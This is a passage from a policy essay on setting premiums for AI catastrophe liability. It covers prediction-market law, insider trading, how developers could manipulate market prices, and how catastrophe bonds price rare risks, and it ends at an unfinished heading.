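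Even when a contract pays, a dollar may be worth more or less than usual. If a disaster left people so poor that an extra dollar was worth three times as much, traders would pay about 1.5 cents for a $1 contract on a 0.5% risk, because it would also serve as insurance. If money bought little afterwards, or if AI had made most traders rich before the disaster, they would pay less than half a cent. An $11 billion loss would barely affect the world economy, so this distortion matters mainly for losses far above the illustrative layer.

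### What American law allows

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates event contracts. *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*, from the Congressional Research Service, quotes the statute that lets the agency block contracts involving war, terrorism, assassination, gaming or activity illegal under federal or state law if it finds them contrary to the public interest. A 2011 CFTC rule banned these categories outright, but the law firm Cahill notes that the rule neither defined them nor required the public-interest analysis.

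In June 2026 the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* proposed factors for that analysis, including whether a contract's price provides useful information. An agency that wanted to set premiums could make a strong case on that factor. On 23 November, Jarvis (2026) reported in *CFTC's Prediction Market Plan Under White House Review* that the CFTC had sent a final rule to the White House for review.

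Congress may remove this discretion. On 19 November the Senate passed the DEATH BETS Act, which would prohibit contracts tied to terrorism, assassination, war, US military operations or an individual's death, according to *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill as Democrats turn up heat* (Grigera Naón, 2026). The House has until 3 January to pass it. Exchanges may also refuse such contracts. Polymarket removed a contract on the detonation of a nuclear weapon after criticism on social media, according to *Senate passes 'Death Bets Act' to ban prediction market contracts* (The Block, 2026).

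The bill would almost certainly apply to a contract on a terrorist attack with an AI-designed pathogen, but probably not to one on accidental losses from an AI system. If an exchange had to exclude deliberate attacks, however, its prices would omit much of the risk. In the agency's worked estimate, the blackout and pathogen scenarios made up 0.3 of the 0.5 percentage points, so an accurate market price for the remaining risk would imply a premium of $20 million instead of $50 million.

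### Insiders

Commodity law allows some trading on private information, such as a wheat farmer hedging on what he knows about his own crop, but forbids trading on information obtained by deception or used in breach of a duty. In April 2026 federal prosecutors charged an American soldier, Gannon Ken Van Dyke, with using advance knowledge of a military operation in Venezuela to bet about $33,000 on Polymarket. They allege that he made more than $400,000, according to This Week in Gambling's *US Senate Passes DEATH BETS Act*. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to begin on 7 December. When the CFTC published its June proposal, Congress had passed none of several bills on insider trading in these markets. Kalshi had just begun to verify the employers of traders in sensitive markets, according to The Block's *CFTC unveils sweeping rule proposal for fast-growing prediction markets*.

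An AI engineer who traded on confidential test results would probably be breaking the law, yet those results would do the most to make the market's prices accurate. If OpenAI's staff had been free to trade in August 2026, the price might have reflected the Medicare intrusion before the company told the Australian government. Insider trading also costs other traders money. Bartlett found that one-sided trading in single-name markets predicted losses for the people who offered the other side. If such losses drove them away, only the agency's subsidy would keep the market open.

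The more serious objection is that an insider could profit from harm she helps to cause. In the subsidised market with b at $1 million, someone who knew that a covered event was coming could make up to $5.3 million, while someone who knew that no event would happen could make only about $5,000. With b at $51 million, an insider who knew that an event was coming could make about $270 million. The subsidy therefore rewards sabotage as well as research, and it rewards insiders who keep quiet about a flaw until they have traded. The temptation is stronger for lesser incidents, because one employee can cause a data leak much more easily than a catastrophe.

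An agency would do better to bar developers' staff from trading and pay them to report concealed incidents directly. A fixed reward does not grow with the damage, and the agency can publish the report so that outside traders can use it. However, rewards suit specific, checkable facts. An engineer with only a bad feeling about a new model could have traded on it, but she would have nothing to report.

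## How a developer could manipulate a market that sets its premium

Most traders can gain only from the contracts they hold. When an agency uses the market price to set a developer's premium, the developer can profit overall by pushing the price down, even if it loses money on its contracts. On the illustrative $10 billion layer, each tenth of a percentage point off the price saves the developer $10 million a year.

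Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, give a parallel from the stock market. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded, share prices pointed to the company responsible months before the official investigation did. If the government had used share prices to assign liability, the companies involved would have had an enormous incentive to manipulate them.

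### What it costs to push the price down

Suppose the agency runs the automated market maker with b set at $10 million, and the contract on one developer's catastrophe trades at 1 cent. The pure premium is then $100 million. The developer can halve it by buying "no" contracts from the market maker until the price falls to half a cent.

The cost follows from the two formulas for the logarithmic scoring rule. Combining them gives:

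C = y − b × ln(price of "yes")

Buying "no" contracts leaves y unchanged, so pushing the price from p down to q costs b × ln(p/q). In this example, the cost is $10 million × ln 2, or $6.93 million.

The developer gets most of this back. The same algebra for the "no" side shows that it receives about 6.98 million contracts, each of which pays $1 if there is no catastrophe. If the true probability is 1%, the push and a later correction by honest traders look like this:

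| | Developer pushes 1% to 0.5% | Honest traders push it back |
|---|---|---|
| Money staked | $6.93 million | $50,400 |
| Result if no catastrophe | $50,400 gain | $50,400 loss |
| Result if catastrophe | $6.93 million loss | $6.93 million gain |
| Expected result | $19,400 loss | $19,400 gain |

If the contracts take a year to settle and the developer could have earned 4% elsewhere, it also gives up about $277,000 in interest. The manipulation therefore costs it roughly $300,000, on average, and saves it $50 million.

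The developer may not even need to wait. The program's charge for a trade depends only on how many contracts traders hold before and after the trade, so if nobody else has traded in the meantime, the developer can sell its contracts back for exactly what it paid. If an agency read the price at noon on a known day, the developer could cut its premium by $50 million by holding a position for ten minutes.

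The risk of losing the $6.93 million stake in a catastrophe is a poor deterrent. If the developer survived, the lost stake would add only 0.7% to the $1 billion retention it would have to pay. If the catastrophe bankrupted the developer, that money would have gone to victims and other creditors anyway, so its shareholders can expect a profit of about $50,000 from the trade before interest, even without the saving on the premium.

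Pushing a price up takes far less money. If a developer's contract correctly trades at half a cent, a competitor can double the price by staking about $50,400, and would expect to lose $15,500 of it. That would add $50 million to the developer's premium. An activist who wanted to punish the developer could do the same.

### Why honest traders may not correct it

In the example, the honest traders can expect to earn a combined $19,400 for restoring the price, but they have a 99% chance of losing their whole stake. Somebody would first have to work out that the probability is 1% and not 0.5%, and the research would probably cost more than $19,400. The developer could also push the price down again the next day.

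Traders might also mistake the manipulation for inside information. The developer knows more about its systems than anyone else, so a sudden fall in the price could mean that insiders have seen good test results. Traders who conclude this will not bid the price back up, and may even lower their own estimates.

The one advantage for traders betting against the developer is that they need much less money. Each time the developer stakes $6.93 million to move the price, they can reverse the move with $50,400. A group of patient traders with a few million dollars could keep this up for months, if they were willing to lose nearly all of it in 99 years out of 100.

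### Experiments with paid manipulators

Early laboratory experiments made manipulation look difficult. In a 2006 study by Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter, people traded an asset with three possible values. Half of them could rule out one wrong value and the rest could rule out the other, so their combined information identified the true value. Some traders also earned a bonus that rose with the median price. According to Deck and colleagues, the manipulation failed because the other traders knew the bonus gave some people a reason to push the price up, and they allowed for it.

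In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues added observers who could watch the market but not trade. The asset was worth either 0 or 100, and each trader had a private hint that was right two-thirds of the time. The manipulators earned more when more observers guessed a target value, which the experimenters had chosen without regard to the asset's true value. The manipulators tried to move the price, but this did not make the observers' guesses less accurate.

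*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) goes further and argues that manipulators can make prices more accurate. In the model, traders don't know exactly what price the manipulator wants, but they correct for the bias they expect, so that bias has no effect. Informed traders profit from the manipulator's unpredictable trades, and the prospect of those profits gives traders a reason to become better informed. In *Rah Price Manipulators*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson concludes that a real-money market should become more accurate as the number of rich interests known to want to manipulate it grows.

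Part of this argument applies well to AI premiums, because everyone would know that a developer wants a low price. But in the model, informed traders profit from the manipulator's losses, so those losses must be large enough to pay for good research. In the example, they come to $19,400.

Deck and colleagues tested manipulators who didn't care about trading losses. They again gave eight traders imperfect hints about an asset worth 0 or 100. Forecasters watched the trading and divided 100 units of experimental money between the two outcomes, and they could revise the split as the market moved. In 16 of the 20 rounds, a well-funded manipulator who knew the true value also traded, and earned money only when forecasters backed the wrong outcome. These manipulators destroyed the market's ability to pool the traders' information and misled the forecasters.

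The researchers deliberately designed the experiment to favour the manipulators, and they ran only one session of it. It still resembles the premium problem more closely than the earlier experiments do, because a developer with $50 million to save can ignore a loss of $19,400. The researchers found that the manipulators mainly distorted completed trades, while the outstanding offers to buy and sell remained informative. An agency could use those offers instead of the last price on an exchange where traders post them, but not in a market run by an automated market maker, which has no such offers.

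### Attempts in real markets

People have tried to manipulate election betting markets for more than a century. *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) found that the effects on prices usually faded quickly. On 15 October 2004, for example, one trader on TradeSports, a Dublin exchange, sold so many contracts on George W. Bush's re-election that the price fell from 54 to 10 in about three minutes. Within minutes of the last sale, the effect was no longer statistically detectable. The effect of a smaller attack a month earlier took about 45 minutes to fade.

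The October attack involved about $20,000, and the trader would have lost over a tenth of that by buying the contracts back immediately. But the *Wall Street Journal* reported the price drop, and a full-page advertisement there would have cost $200,000. If the trader wanted publicity, a drop lasting a few minutes was enough. A drop that short could also be enough for a developer to lower its premium if the agency reads the price at a predictable time.

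Rhode and Strumpf also ran an experiment during the 2000 election on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange run by the University of Iowa. They made 11 planned trades worth a total of $3,116, about 2% of the market's volume, and used a digit of the Dow Jones share index to choose which party to buy. On average, half of the effect on prices disappeared within two hours and all of it within twelve. When they traded in two linked markets at once, as somebody with inside information might, the effect lasted about a day.

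Their third source was election betting in New York between 1880 and 1944, when party operatives bet openly. Prices usually returned to about their old level within days of an alleged manipulation, though the effects seemed to last longer when local races were included.

A trader with more money had more success moving a market's price in 2012. *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Rothschild and Sethi, 2015) examines nearly 300,000 transactions on Intrade, an Irish exchange that handled more than $230 million in wagers on that year's presidential election. One account supplied about a third of the money bet on Mitt Romney in the last two weeks, and eventually lost $6.88 million.

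On election day, this trader posted such large offers that Barack Obama's price on Intrade could not rise much above 70. Obama's price on Betfair, a British exchange, was climbing as results came in. Between 7.30 and 9 p.m., the trader spent over $375,000 to hold the Intrade price in place, then withdrew, and the price quickly jumped to Betfair's level. The trader used standing offers to distort the price, although such offers had stayed informative in the laboratory.

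Nobody has proved the trader's motive. The trader may have believed Romney would win, although Romney contracts were consistently cheaper on Betfair. Rothschild and Sethi think it more plausible that the trader wanted to keep up donations, morale and turnout. They also note that Intrade forecast the election accurately overall. The case shows that one trader with enough money can hold a price for hours in a busy market, even while a lot of public information is coming out. The trader lost almost exactly the amount staked in the worked example, but lost it on an election Romney might well have won, whereas the developer would lose its stake in one year out of 100.

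The best evidence on thin markets comes from Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*. They ran an experiment on Manifold, where people bet with a site currency that they could turn into charitable donations. In each of 817 markets, they randomly pushed the price up by five percentage points, pushed it down by five, or left it alone. The average market had 27 traders. The initial ten-point gap between the markets pushed up and those pushed down shrank to 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60.

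The pushes faded faster in markets with more traders. In markets above the median, a third of the effect disappeared within a week, compared with 17% in the rest. Where the same question also appeared on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site, 47% of the effect disappeared in that time, compared with 23% elsewhere, though chance could explain this second difference more easily. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that traders with an outside estimate rely less on the market price. In their simulations, a push did not fade at all if traders adopted the market price as their own belief.

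The two researchers repeated the experiment in 110 markets with a currency that users could redeem for dollars. They moved each price by four points, at an average cost of $15.72. The gap closed faster this time, but it was still there six days later, when the site shut down most of these markets.

### What applies to rare catastrophes

A contract on whether one developer will cause a catastrophe lacks most of what protected the election markets that Rhode and Strumpf studied. Those markets all had many active traders with diverse opinions, and frequent news about the candidates. The outcome was usually only weeks or months away, and when prices were near 50 cents, a trader who corrected a mistake could expect to win the bet about half the time. So Rhode and Strumpf's finding that prices recover within hours or days probably does not apply to a catastrophe contract.

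Rasooly and Rozzi's results seem more relevant, but they don't settle the matter either. To save money, the researchers left out markets that would have cost more than about $2 to move by five points, which removed many with prices near zero. Nobody appears to have tested whether a push from 1% to 0.5% lasts. The researchers suspect that their own pushes lasted partly because they were small enough to leave the price looking plausible. A push from 1% to 0.5% would be even less noticeable, but it would halve the premium.

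Contracts on lesser incidents should be harder to manipulate. Suppose a contract on a loss above $100 million correctly trades at 20 cents, and the developer pushes it to 10. The stake is again $6.93 million, but the expected loss is about $444,000, 23 times the expected loss from halving a price of 1 cent. Honest traders could expect to collect that money and would be right often enough to stay interested. Estimating catastrophe risk from lesser incidents would remain the weak point, but a developer's trades cannot change how the two are related.

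### Making manipulation harder

The simplest defence is to average the price over several months instead of reading it on one day. This would defeat a brief attack like the ones on TradeSports. It would help less in a thin market, because more than half of the average push to prices on Manifold remained after 60 days.

Averaging works much better if honest traders keep correcting the price. If the agency uses the average over 250 working days, the developer has to repeat its push on every one of them. It would expect to lose about $4.9 million on its trades. Its stakes would also build up to $1.7 billion, costing it about $35 million in lost interest during that year and more before the contracts settled. Most of that cost disappears if the exchange pays interest on stakes. An agency would therefore have to choose between paying interest, which makes low prices more accurate, and withholding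 it, which makes them more expensive to manipulate.

Long averages also respond slowly. If a developer's risk doubled one month before renewal, from 0.5% to 1%, a twelve-month average would rise by only about 0.04 percentage points.

A larger subsidy raises the cost of pushing the price in proportion to b. But b would have to be about $26 billion for the expected trading loss alone to cancel a $50 million saving. The agency could then lose up to $118 billion on the contract in a catastrophe, nearly 12 times what the insurance would pay. A moderate increase in the subsidy makes more sense as a way to attract informed traders, although it would also raise the agency's possible loss and the reward for sabotage.

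Position limits could do more if they capped the money each account can stake. If the cap were $100,000, the developer would need 70 accounts to halve the price, while an honest trader could restore it with one. A limit on the number of contracts would not have this advantage, because the developer and the honest trader would have to buy the same number. Limits need not ruin a market's accuracy. The Iowa exchange allowed each participant to stake at most $500 and still usually forecast elections better than polls. However, a $100,000 cap would not stop a competitor from pushing the price up with $50,400, so the agency might also need to limit the number of contracts.

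All of these limits depend on knowing who is behind each account. Disclosing this would also help honest traders, who could give less weight to a fall in the price if they knew that the developer had caused it. On Intrade, outsiders noticed the lopsided offers on election day but could not see who had made them. A trader who has paid for research may not want others to copy her trades, so the exchange could give identities to the agency at once and publish them after a delay.

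Rhode and Strumpf found that trader anonymity made no obvious difference. But the markets they studied had many traders ready to correct a price no matter who had moved it, and a catastrophe market might have only a few.

An outright ban on trading by developers seems necessary, but it would be easy to define too narrowly, because the premium saving ultimately benefits shareholders. An investor with 5% of the company would gain $2.5 million from the push, more than eight times its cost including interest. The break-even holding is only about 0.6%, and many large funds would hold more than that. The ban would therefore have to cover significant shareholders, lenders and business partners as well as subsidiaries and staff. If the chance of detection were one in five, the same as for collusion on Trout's survey, the fine would have to exceed $250 million to deter manipulation.

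A developer could still move the price even if a ban stopped all of its trading. Rasooly and Rozzi raise the possibility that someone could manipulate a market through comments alone. A developer could also publish only its most reassuring test results, or train a model to do well on an auditor's test.

Alternatively, the agency could set the premium by some other method and use the market only to trigger a review. It would reconsider the premium if the average price stayed above a threshold for, say, two weeks. A low price would never lead to a discount, so the developer could no longer save $50 million just by trading. A competitor who pushed the price up would take up some of the agency's staff time, but would not directly raise anybody's premium.

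The developer would still have a reason to keep the market price below the threshold that triggers a review. If it thought a review had a 50% chance of raising its premium by $50 million, avoiding the review would save it $25 million on average. The agency would therefore need other grounds for starting a review, such as an incident report, and a fixed date for the next one regardless of the price.

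The agency might also dismiss a real alarm as manipulation. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, ran an experiment in which managers could base decisions on market prices. When manipulators were present, the managers made too little use of the information in the prices. They also made worse decisions when they only suspected manipulation and nobody was manipulating the market. The agency could guard against this by making the review compulsory once the price crosses the threshold, and by publishing its reasons if it then leaves the premium unchanged.

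## Catastrophe bonds as a price for AI risk

Honest traders in the prediction market above could expect only $19,400 for correcting a manipulated price. Catastrophe bonds pay much better for studying a rare risk. If investors put $500 million into a bond that pays 12% a year for bearing an expected loss of 2%, they can expect to earn about $50 million a year on top of ordinary interest. That would pay for serious research, and an agency might hope to infer the probability of a catastrophe from the price investors accept.

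### How the bond works

The sponsor, the company that wants cover, sets up a separate legal entity called a special purpose vehicle. The vehicle sells the bond to investors and holds their money as collateral, typically in safe assets such as Treasury bills. The sponsor pays a yearly spread, in effect an insurance premium, which investors receive together with the interest on the collateral as the bond's coupon. If nothing sets off the trigger, investors get their principal back at the end of the term. Otherwise the vehicle releases some or all of the collateral to pay for the loss. Because this money is set aside in advance, the payout doesn't depend on whether an insurer can pay.

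A bond that the insurer Oak Global sponsored in 2026 shows how partial losses work. Under the terms first offered, investors would begin to lose principal when a year's counted losses passed $240 million and would lose all of it at $365 million, according to Artemis' *Arthur Re Ltd*. At $302.5 million they would lose half. The estimated chance of any loss was 4.6% a year, but the expected loss was 3.29% of the principal because some losses would be partial. Investors eventually accepted a spread of 7%, according to Artemis' *Oak Global secures 100% upsized $150m debut Quercian Re 2026-1*.

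Traders usually quote the spread as a multiple of the expected loss. Here the multiple is 7 ÷ 3.29, or 2.1. The average multiple on new bonds was 2.29 in the second quarter of 2026, with an average spread of 6.63%, according to Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026). The average multiple had been 3.14 a year earlier and 4.82 in the same quarter of 2023.

Multiples tend to be higher for rarer events, and some of the 2026 bonds with an expected loss below 1% had multiples above 10. In the illustrative case, where the pure premium is $50 million, a bond at the average multiple would cost the developer about $115 million a year, and one at a multiple of 10 would cost $500 million.

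### Reti and Weil's proposal

In *AI Governance through Markets* (2025), Tomei, Jain and Franklin suggested that large AI incidents might prompt insurers to pass such risks to investors through catastrophe bonds. Reti and Weil quantified the idea in AI Frontiers in January 2026. Under their proposal, frontier developers would sponsor the bonds themselves, and regulators could require a minimum amount of cover for a licence. Each developer would pay a base coupon plus a surcharge that varied with its score on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent rating of its safety practices.

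They assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want a multiple of 4 to 6, because the risk is new and hard to model. They then add the expected loss to the multiple, which gives 10–14%. But a multiple normally describes the whole spread, expected loss included, so the same assumptions should give 8–12%. If five developers paid about $10 million a year each, the difference would affect how much cover they could buy:

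| | Reti and Weil's formula | Usual definition of the multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% | (4 to 6) × 2% |
| Yearly cost | 10–14% | 8–12% |
| Collateral for $50 million a year | $350–500 million | $415–625 million |

The correction slightly helps Reti and Weil's case, since the same money buys about a fifth more cover. The 2% matters more, but they estimate it without deriving it. If all five developers shared one pool, and any covered event used it up, 2% would mean about 0.4% for each developer, close to the 0.5% in the illustrative case. Even $500 million is only a twentieth of the $10 billion layer, though Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years, with help from regulatory mandates.

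Because of the surcharge, the coupon would follow the index after the sale, whatever investors thought. An agency that wanted a market estimate of the risk would have to look at the bond's resale price. Suppose the index raises the coupon by two percentage points, but investors want four for the extra risk. With a year left to run, the bond should then trade about two points below face value. A price close to face value would suggest that investors thought the increase was about right.

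### A model of the yield

Another proposal, for "AI risk bonds", is aimed more at misbehaviour by current AI systems than at catastrophes. Each developer would choose its own trigger, such as a sustained run of confident falsehoods in work where accuracy matters. Accredited auditors would rate the developer's risk management and its trigger, and investors would rely on those ratings to decide what yield to demand.

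The proposal comes with a simple model of that yield. An investor puts all her money either into a safe asset, which turns each dollar into r dollars, or into the bond, which turns it into R dollars unless the trigger is met, in which case she loses everything. She believes that this has probability p. Her dislike of risk is a number, a, and she values a final wealth of w at 1 − e^(−aw). In a competitive market the two choices must be equally attractive:

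1 − e^(−ar) = (1 − p) × (1 − e^(−aR))

Solving for the extra return on the bond gives:

R − r = (1/a) × ln[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p × e^(ar))]

The probability p depends on investors' beliefs about the AI system's impact, which follow a bell-shaped logistic curve with mean μ and width s. If the trigger is an impact of τ or worse, then p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^((μ − τ)/s)). The yield therefore falls when investors expect the system to do more good. It also falls when they become more certain about its effects, provided the expected impact is better than the trigger.

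Suppose the safe asset pays 4%, a is 2 and p is 2%. The investor then wants an extra return of 7.7%. If the developer publishes information that narrows the curve by a tenth, p falls to 1.3% and the extra return to 4.8%, which would be a strong reward for openness. But candid disclosure can also reveal a problem, which would lower μ or widen the curve. Since the yield depends only on what investors believe, a developer could do just as well by publishing only its reassuring test results.

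### Cyber, terrorism and data-centre bonds

Investors have not yet bought a bond whose price reflects an AI developer's conduct. The closest precedents are bonds that cover cyberattacks and terrorism, for which past losses are also a poor guide to future ones.

The insurer Beazley sponsored what it described as the first cyber catastrophe bond in January 2023, as Araullo reports in *Beazley adds $300m cyber cat bond as ILS strategy deepens*. Its $300 million bond for 2026 was the largest so far. According to Artemis, the bond's three parts of $140 million, $100 million and $60 million paid spreads of 7%, 9% and 10.5%. Artemis reported an expected loss of 2.05% on the last part, so its spread was 5.1 times the expected loss.

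Pool Re, which reinsures British insurers against terrorism, raised £100 million with a catastrophe bond in 2026 at a spread of 5.5%. Artemis' *Pool Re secures £100m of terrorism retro* puts the spread at 2.18 times the expected loss, which implies an expected loss of about 2.5%. That multiple has been between 2.18 and 2.32 for all four of Pool Re's bonds since 2019.

| Bond | Size | Expected loss | Spread | Multiple |
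|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beazley cyber, riskiest part | $60 million | 2.05% | 10.5% | 5.1 |
| Pool Re terrorism | £100 million | 2.5% | 5.5% | 2.2 |
| Oak Global natural disasters | $150 million | 3.29% | 7% | 2.1 |

The cyber bond supports Reti and Weil's assumption of a multiple between 4 and 6. The terrorism bond suggests that investors don't always demand extra for a danger that depends on human decisions, although they may have accepted a low multiple for other reasons, such as to diversify. Neither bond closely resembles one an AI developer would issue. Beazley and Pool Re pass on losses from policies that cover many businesses, whereas the risk in a developer's bond would depend on the developer's own conduct, about which it knows far more than the buyers.

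The cyber market is also still small. Artemis' *Hannover Re's Kaith Re structure issues $20m Seaside Re private catastrophe bond* (2026) mentions a $35 million bond for cloud outages. Artemis' *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond* (2026) reports that Beazley was seeking at least $200 million from a new bond in November. But Artemis reported that sponsors were not expected to renew some of the cyber bonds maturing in early 2026.

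Insurers also plan bonds for AI data centres, but these would cover harm to the data centres rather than harm caused by AI. Singh's *Why insurers are turning to hedge funds* cites a Financial Times report that such bonds could provide up to $1 billion of cover for one data centre or a group of them, mainly against severe natural disasters such as earthquakes and hurricanes. Investors would not lose money if a model trained in a covered data centre helped someone make a pathogen. Insurers are considering other investment structures for cyberattacks and business interruption, but those too would cover harm to the data centre. Brad Adderley, a lawyer who works on catastrophe bonds, expects bonds to provide only part of the cover and told Mondaq's *Commingling Of Risks* (2026) that it is uncertain when data centres will have their full effect on the market.

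### Why the price does not reveal the probability

Suppose a developer's bond sells at a spread of 12%, and any covered event would wipe out the principal. To find the probability, an agency has to divide by the multiple, which it cannot observe. If the agency then used the result to price the illustrative $10 billion layer, the pure premium would depend on which multiple it chose:

| Assumed multiple | Reason for choosing it | Implied probability | Pure premium |
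|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Top of Reti and Weil's range | 2% | $200 million |
| 5.1 | Beazley's cyber bond | 2.3% | $230 million |
| 4 | Bottom of Reti and Weil's range | 3% | $300 million |
| 3 | Roughly the market average in 2025 | 4% | $400 million |
| 2.2 | Pool Re's terrorism bond | 5.5% | $550 million |

The yield model has the same problem. If the safe interest rate is 4%, an extra return of 12% fits a probability of 2% if a is 2.5, 3% if a is 2, and 5.8% if a is 1. The model also assumes that the investor puts everything into one bond. A fund that holds dozens of bonds would want less compensation for a risk specific to one developer, so the same 12% would imply a higher probability.

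The agency also cannot use a fixed multiple, because spreads change with the supply of money. The premium investors could earn fell from roughly 11% in early 2023 to about 5.2% three years later. Swiss Re attributed the fall to new capital entering the market, according to Bloomberg's *Catastrophe-Bond Risk Premia Drop to Rates Last Seen in 2022*. An agency using a fixed multiple would have concluded that disasters had become less than half as likely. Spreads also respond to recent storm seasons, though one season is weak evidence of the danger in the next. They widened after Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, according to GARP (2025), and narrowed after an unusually quiet storm season in 2026, according to Moneycab's *Markt für Katastrophenanleihen steuert laut Studie auf erneutes Rekordjahr zu* (2026).

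Investors in hurricane bonds accept modest spreads partly because hurricanes seldom coincide with a stock market crash. An AI catastrophe might well cause one. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the top AI-related companies have produced about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT appeared. If investors minded losing a dollar in a crash twice as much as losing one in an ordinary year, they would want a 4% spread for a 2% expected loss, before adding anything for uncertainty. Reti and Weil suggest that buyers could hedge by betting against technology shares. If the hedge cost 1.5% of the principal a year, buyers would want the developer to pay a spread 1.5 percentage points higher, and the agency might mistake the increase for extra risk.

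The expected loss usually comes from a modelling firm, and investors rely on it heavily. Bury reported in *Cat bond investors prepare to navigate softer phase of pricing cycle* (2025) that a new storm model from the firm Verisk was raising the expected losses on bonds that pay on total losses over a period, even though the bonds hadn't changed. For AI, the modeller would probably use an event tree much like the agency's own. If the modeller puts the expected loss at 2% and investors simply multiply it by 4, an agency that divides the 8% spread by 4 will get back the modeller's 2%, so the result doesn't independently confirm the estimate.

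Bond prices are more useful for comparing developers. If five developers sold bonds in the same week with the same trigger, term and size, the state of the market would affect all five spreads, and the agency could learn something from the differences. It would still have to correct for the fact that safer bonds pay a higher multiple of their expected loss. A developer with a 1% expected loss might pay a spread of 5% (a multiple of 5), while one with a 3% expected loss might pay 9% (a multiple of 3). If the agency set premiums in proportion to these spreads, the second developer would pay only 1.8 times as much as the first for three times the risk.

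The comparison would also go out of date during a three-year term like that of Oak Global's bond, because AI capabilities change so quickly. Resale prices could reflect the change, but only if investors traded the bonds often enough.

### What a failed sale would mean

Trout and colleagues doubt that catastrophe bonds would reveal the price of AI risk. They argue that the product is complex and that developers know much more than investors, so someone would still have to do an expensive risk assessment before a bond could be sold. They conclude that bonds cannot replace standards, underwriting and audits. Bonds are also expensive because investors must put up the full amount of cover in advance, and bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover.

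The disagreement with Reti and Weil is only about how much investors would add to the auditors' work. Their plan already requires outside audits, public disclosure of risk measures and a safety index. Weil is also listed as a co-author of the report by Trout and colleagues, though its co-authors do not necessarily endorse every claim in it.

Reti and Weil respond to the worry that nobody would buy the bonds. They argue that a failure to sell at plausible prices would itself suggest that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. This is partly right, but a sale could also fail because investors are very risk-averse. In the yield model, no return is high enough to attract them once p reaches e^(−ar). With safe interest at 4%, that happens at 7.4% if their risk aversion, a, is 2.5 and at 35% if a is 1.

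The market could also collapse if investors cannot tell safer developers from riskier ones. Suppose half the developers have an expected loss of 1% and half have one of 5%. Investors who charge four times the expected loss would use the average of 3% and charge everyone 12%. The safer developers, whose own risk would justify only 4%, might drop out. The price for the rest would then rise to 20%, and the market might collapse. Compulsory cover would keep the safer developers in, but they would overpay until audits could distinguish them from the others.

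Size is another obstacle. The largest bond of the second quarter of 2026 was State Farm's, at $1.5 billion. Artemis' *Catastrophe Bonds, ILS, Reinsurance, Risk Transfer* put the outstanding market at $67.6 billion in late November. Five developers that each wanted a $10 billion layer would need $50 billion, about three-quarters of that total. If such an offering failed, the agency would learn mainly that it was too big. A better test would be to offer a small bond, perhaps $100 million, for each developer on identical terms. If investors bought four of the bonds and refused the fifth, the agency would have good reason to inspect the fifth developer.

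### How a developer could lower its spread

As with the pandemic bonds, a narrower trigger would lower the price without reducing the danger. If a developer excluded catastrophes caused by stolen copies of its model, and that cut the expected loss from 2% to 1%, a spread of five times the expected loss would fall from 10% to 5%, saving $25 million a year on a $500 million bond.

The proposal for AI risk bonds relies on investors to prevent this by demanding a higher yield when a trigger is too narrow or too vague. They probably would for a vague trigger, since they might lose their money in a dispute over what it meant. But a narrow trigger protects investors, and in the proposal's model a trigger that is harder to reach lowers the yield. A narrow trigger harms the victims who go unpaid, and they have no part in the sale. Tomei and colleagues cite the CrowdStrike incident of 2024, when a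 faulty security update crashed computers around the world, as a case where triggers based on measured events did not match actual losses. A developer that drafted its own trigger could create such a gap on purpose, so the agency should write the same trigger for all developers.

The developer can also make the risk look smaller through its choice of modeller. If three firms put the expected loss at 1%, 2% and 4%, the developer can hire the first and never mention the others. Experienced investors may suspect this and ask for a higher multiple, but they would have to guess how much higher. The agency could instead appoint the modeller, charge the developer for the work, and publish a second firm's estimate next to the first.

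The developer could also lower the spread by having a connected fund buy part of the bond. Suppose outside investors would buy $300 million of a $500 million bond at a spread of 8% but would take the whole bond only at 12%. If the fund bought the other $200 million, the bond would sell at 8%. An agency that divided the spread by 4 would then cut the pure premium on the $10 billion layer from $300 million to $200 million. The developer's spread payments on the fund's share would stay within the group. If the fund could have earned six percentage points more elsewhere, it would give up $12 million a year in returns to save the developer $100 million.

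After a catastrophe, $200 million of the $500 million in collateral would be the group's own money, so the group would have transferred less risk than it claimed. Banning the developer and its affiliates from buying the bond would help, but the developer's large shareholders would have the same motive, as they would in a prediction market. The agency should also require the banks that sell the bond to disclose every order, with the buyer's name and the lowest spread it would accept. The agency could then leave out the connected fund and see that outside investors alone would have wanted 12%.

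## Charging for uncertainty about the probability

The imaginary panel of four experts put the annual chance of a covered loss at 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 3%. Their average gives a pure premium of $110 million on the $10 billion layer, but the individual estimates give premiums from $10 million to $300 million. An insurer may want to charge extra for carrying a risk that experts disagree about this much. Whether a developer should have to pay that extra charge is less clear, particularly if the premium goes to the state.

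### Risk and ambiguity

An insurer of AI catastrophes faces both risk and ambiguity, whereas a casino running a roulette wheel faces only risk, because it knows the probability of every number.

Ambiguity does not change the expected loss. If the true probability is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, the chance of a payout is 1%, the same as if everyone agreed on 1%. An insurer that cared only about its average profit would charge $100 million for the layer in either case.

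Uncertainty about the probability matters when an insurer covers several developers, because an estimate that is wrong for one is probably wrong for all. If an insurer covers five developers, each with an independent 1% chance of a covered event in a year, the chance of two or more payouts that year is about 0.10%. If the probability is instead equally likely to be 0.1% for all five or 1.9% for all five, the expected payout is the same, but the chance of two or more payouts rises to about 0.17%. An insurer that worries about bad years has a reason to charge extra for that. With only one developer, the chance of a payout is 1% in both cases, so standard economic theory gives no reason to charge extra.

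### What loss-free years teach

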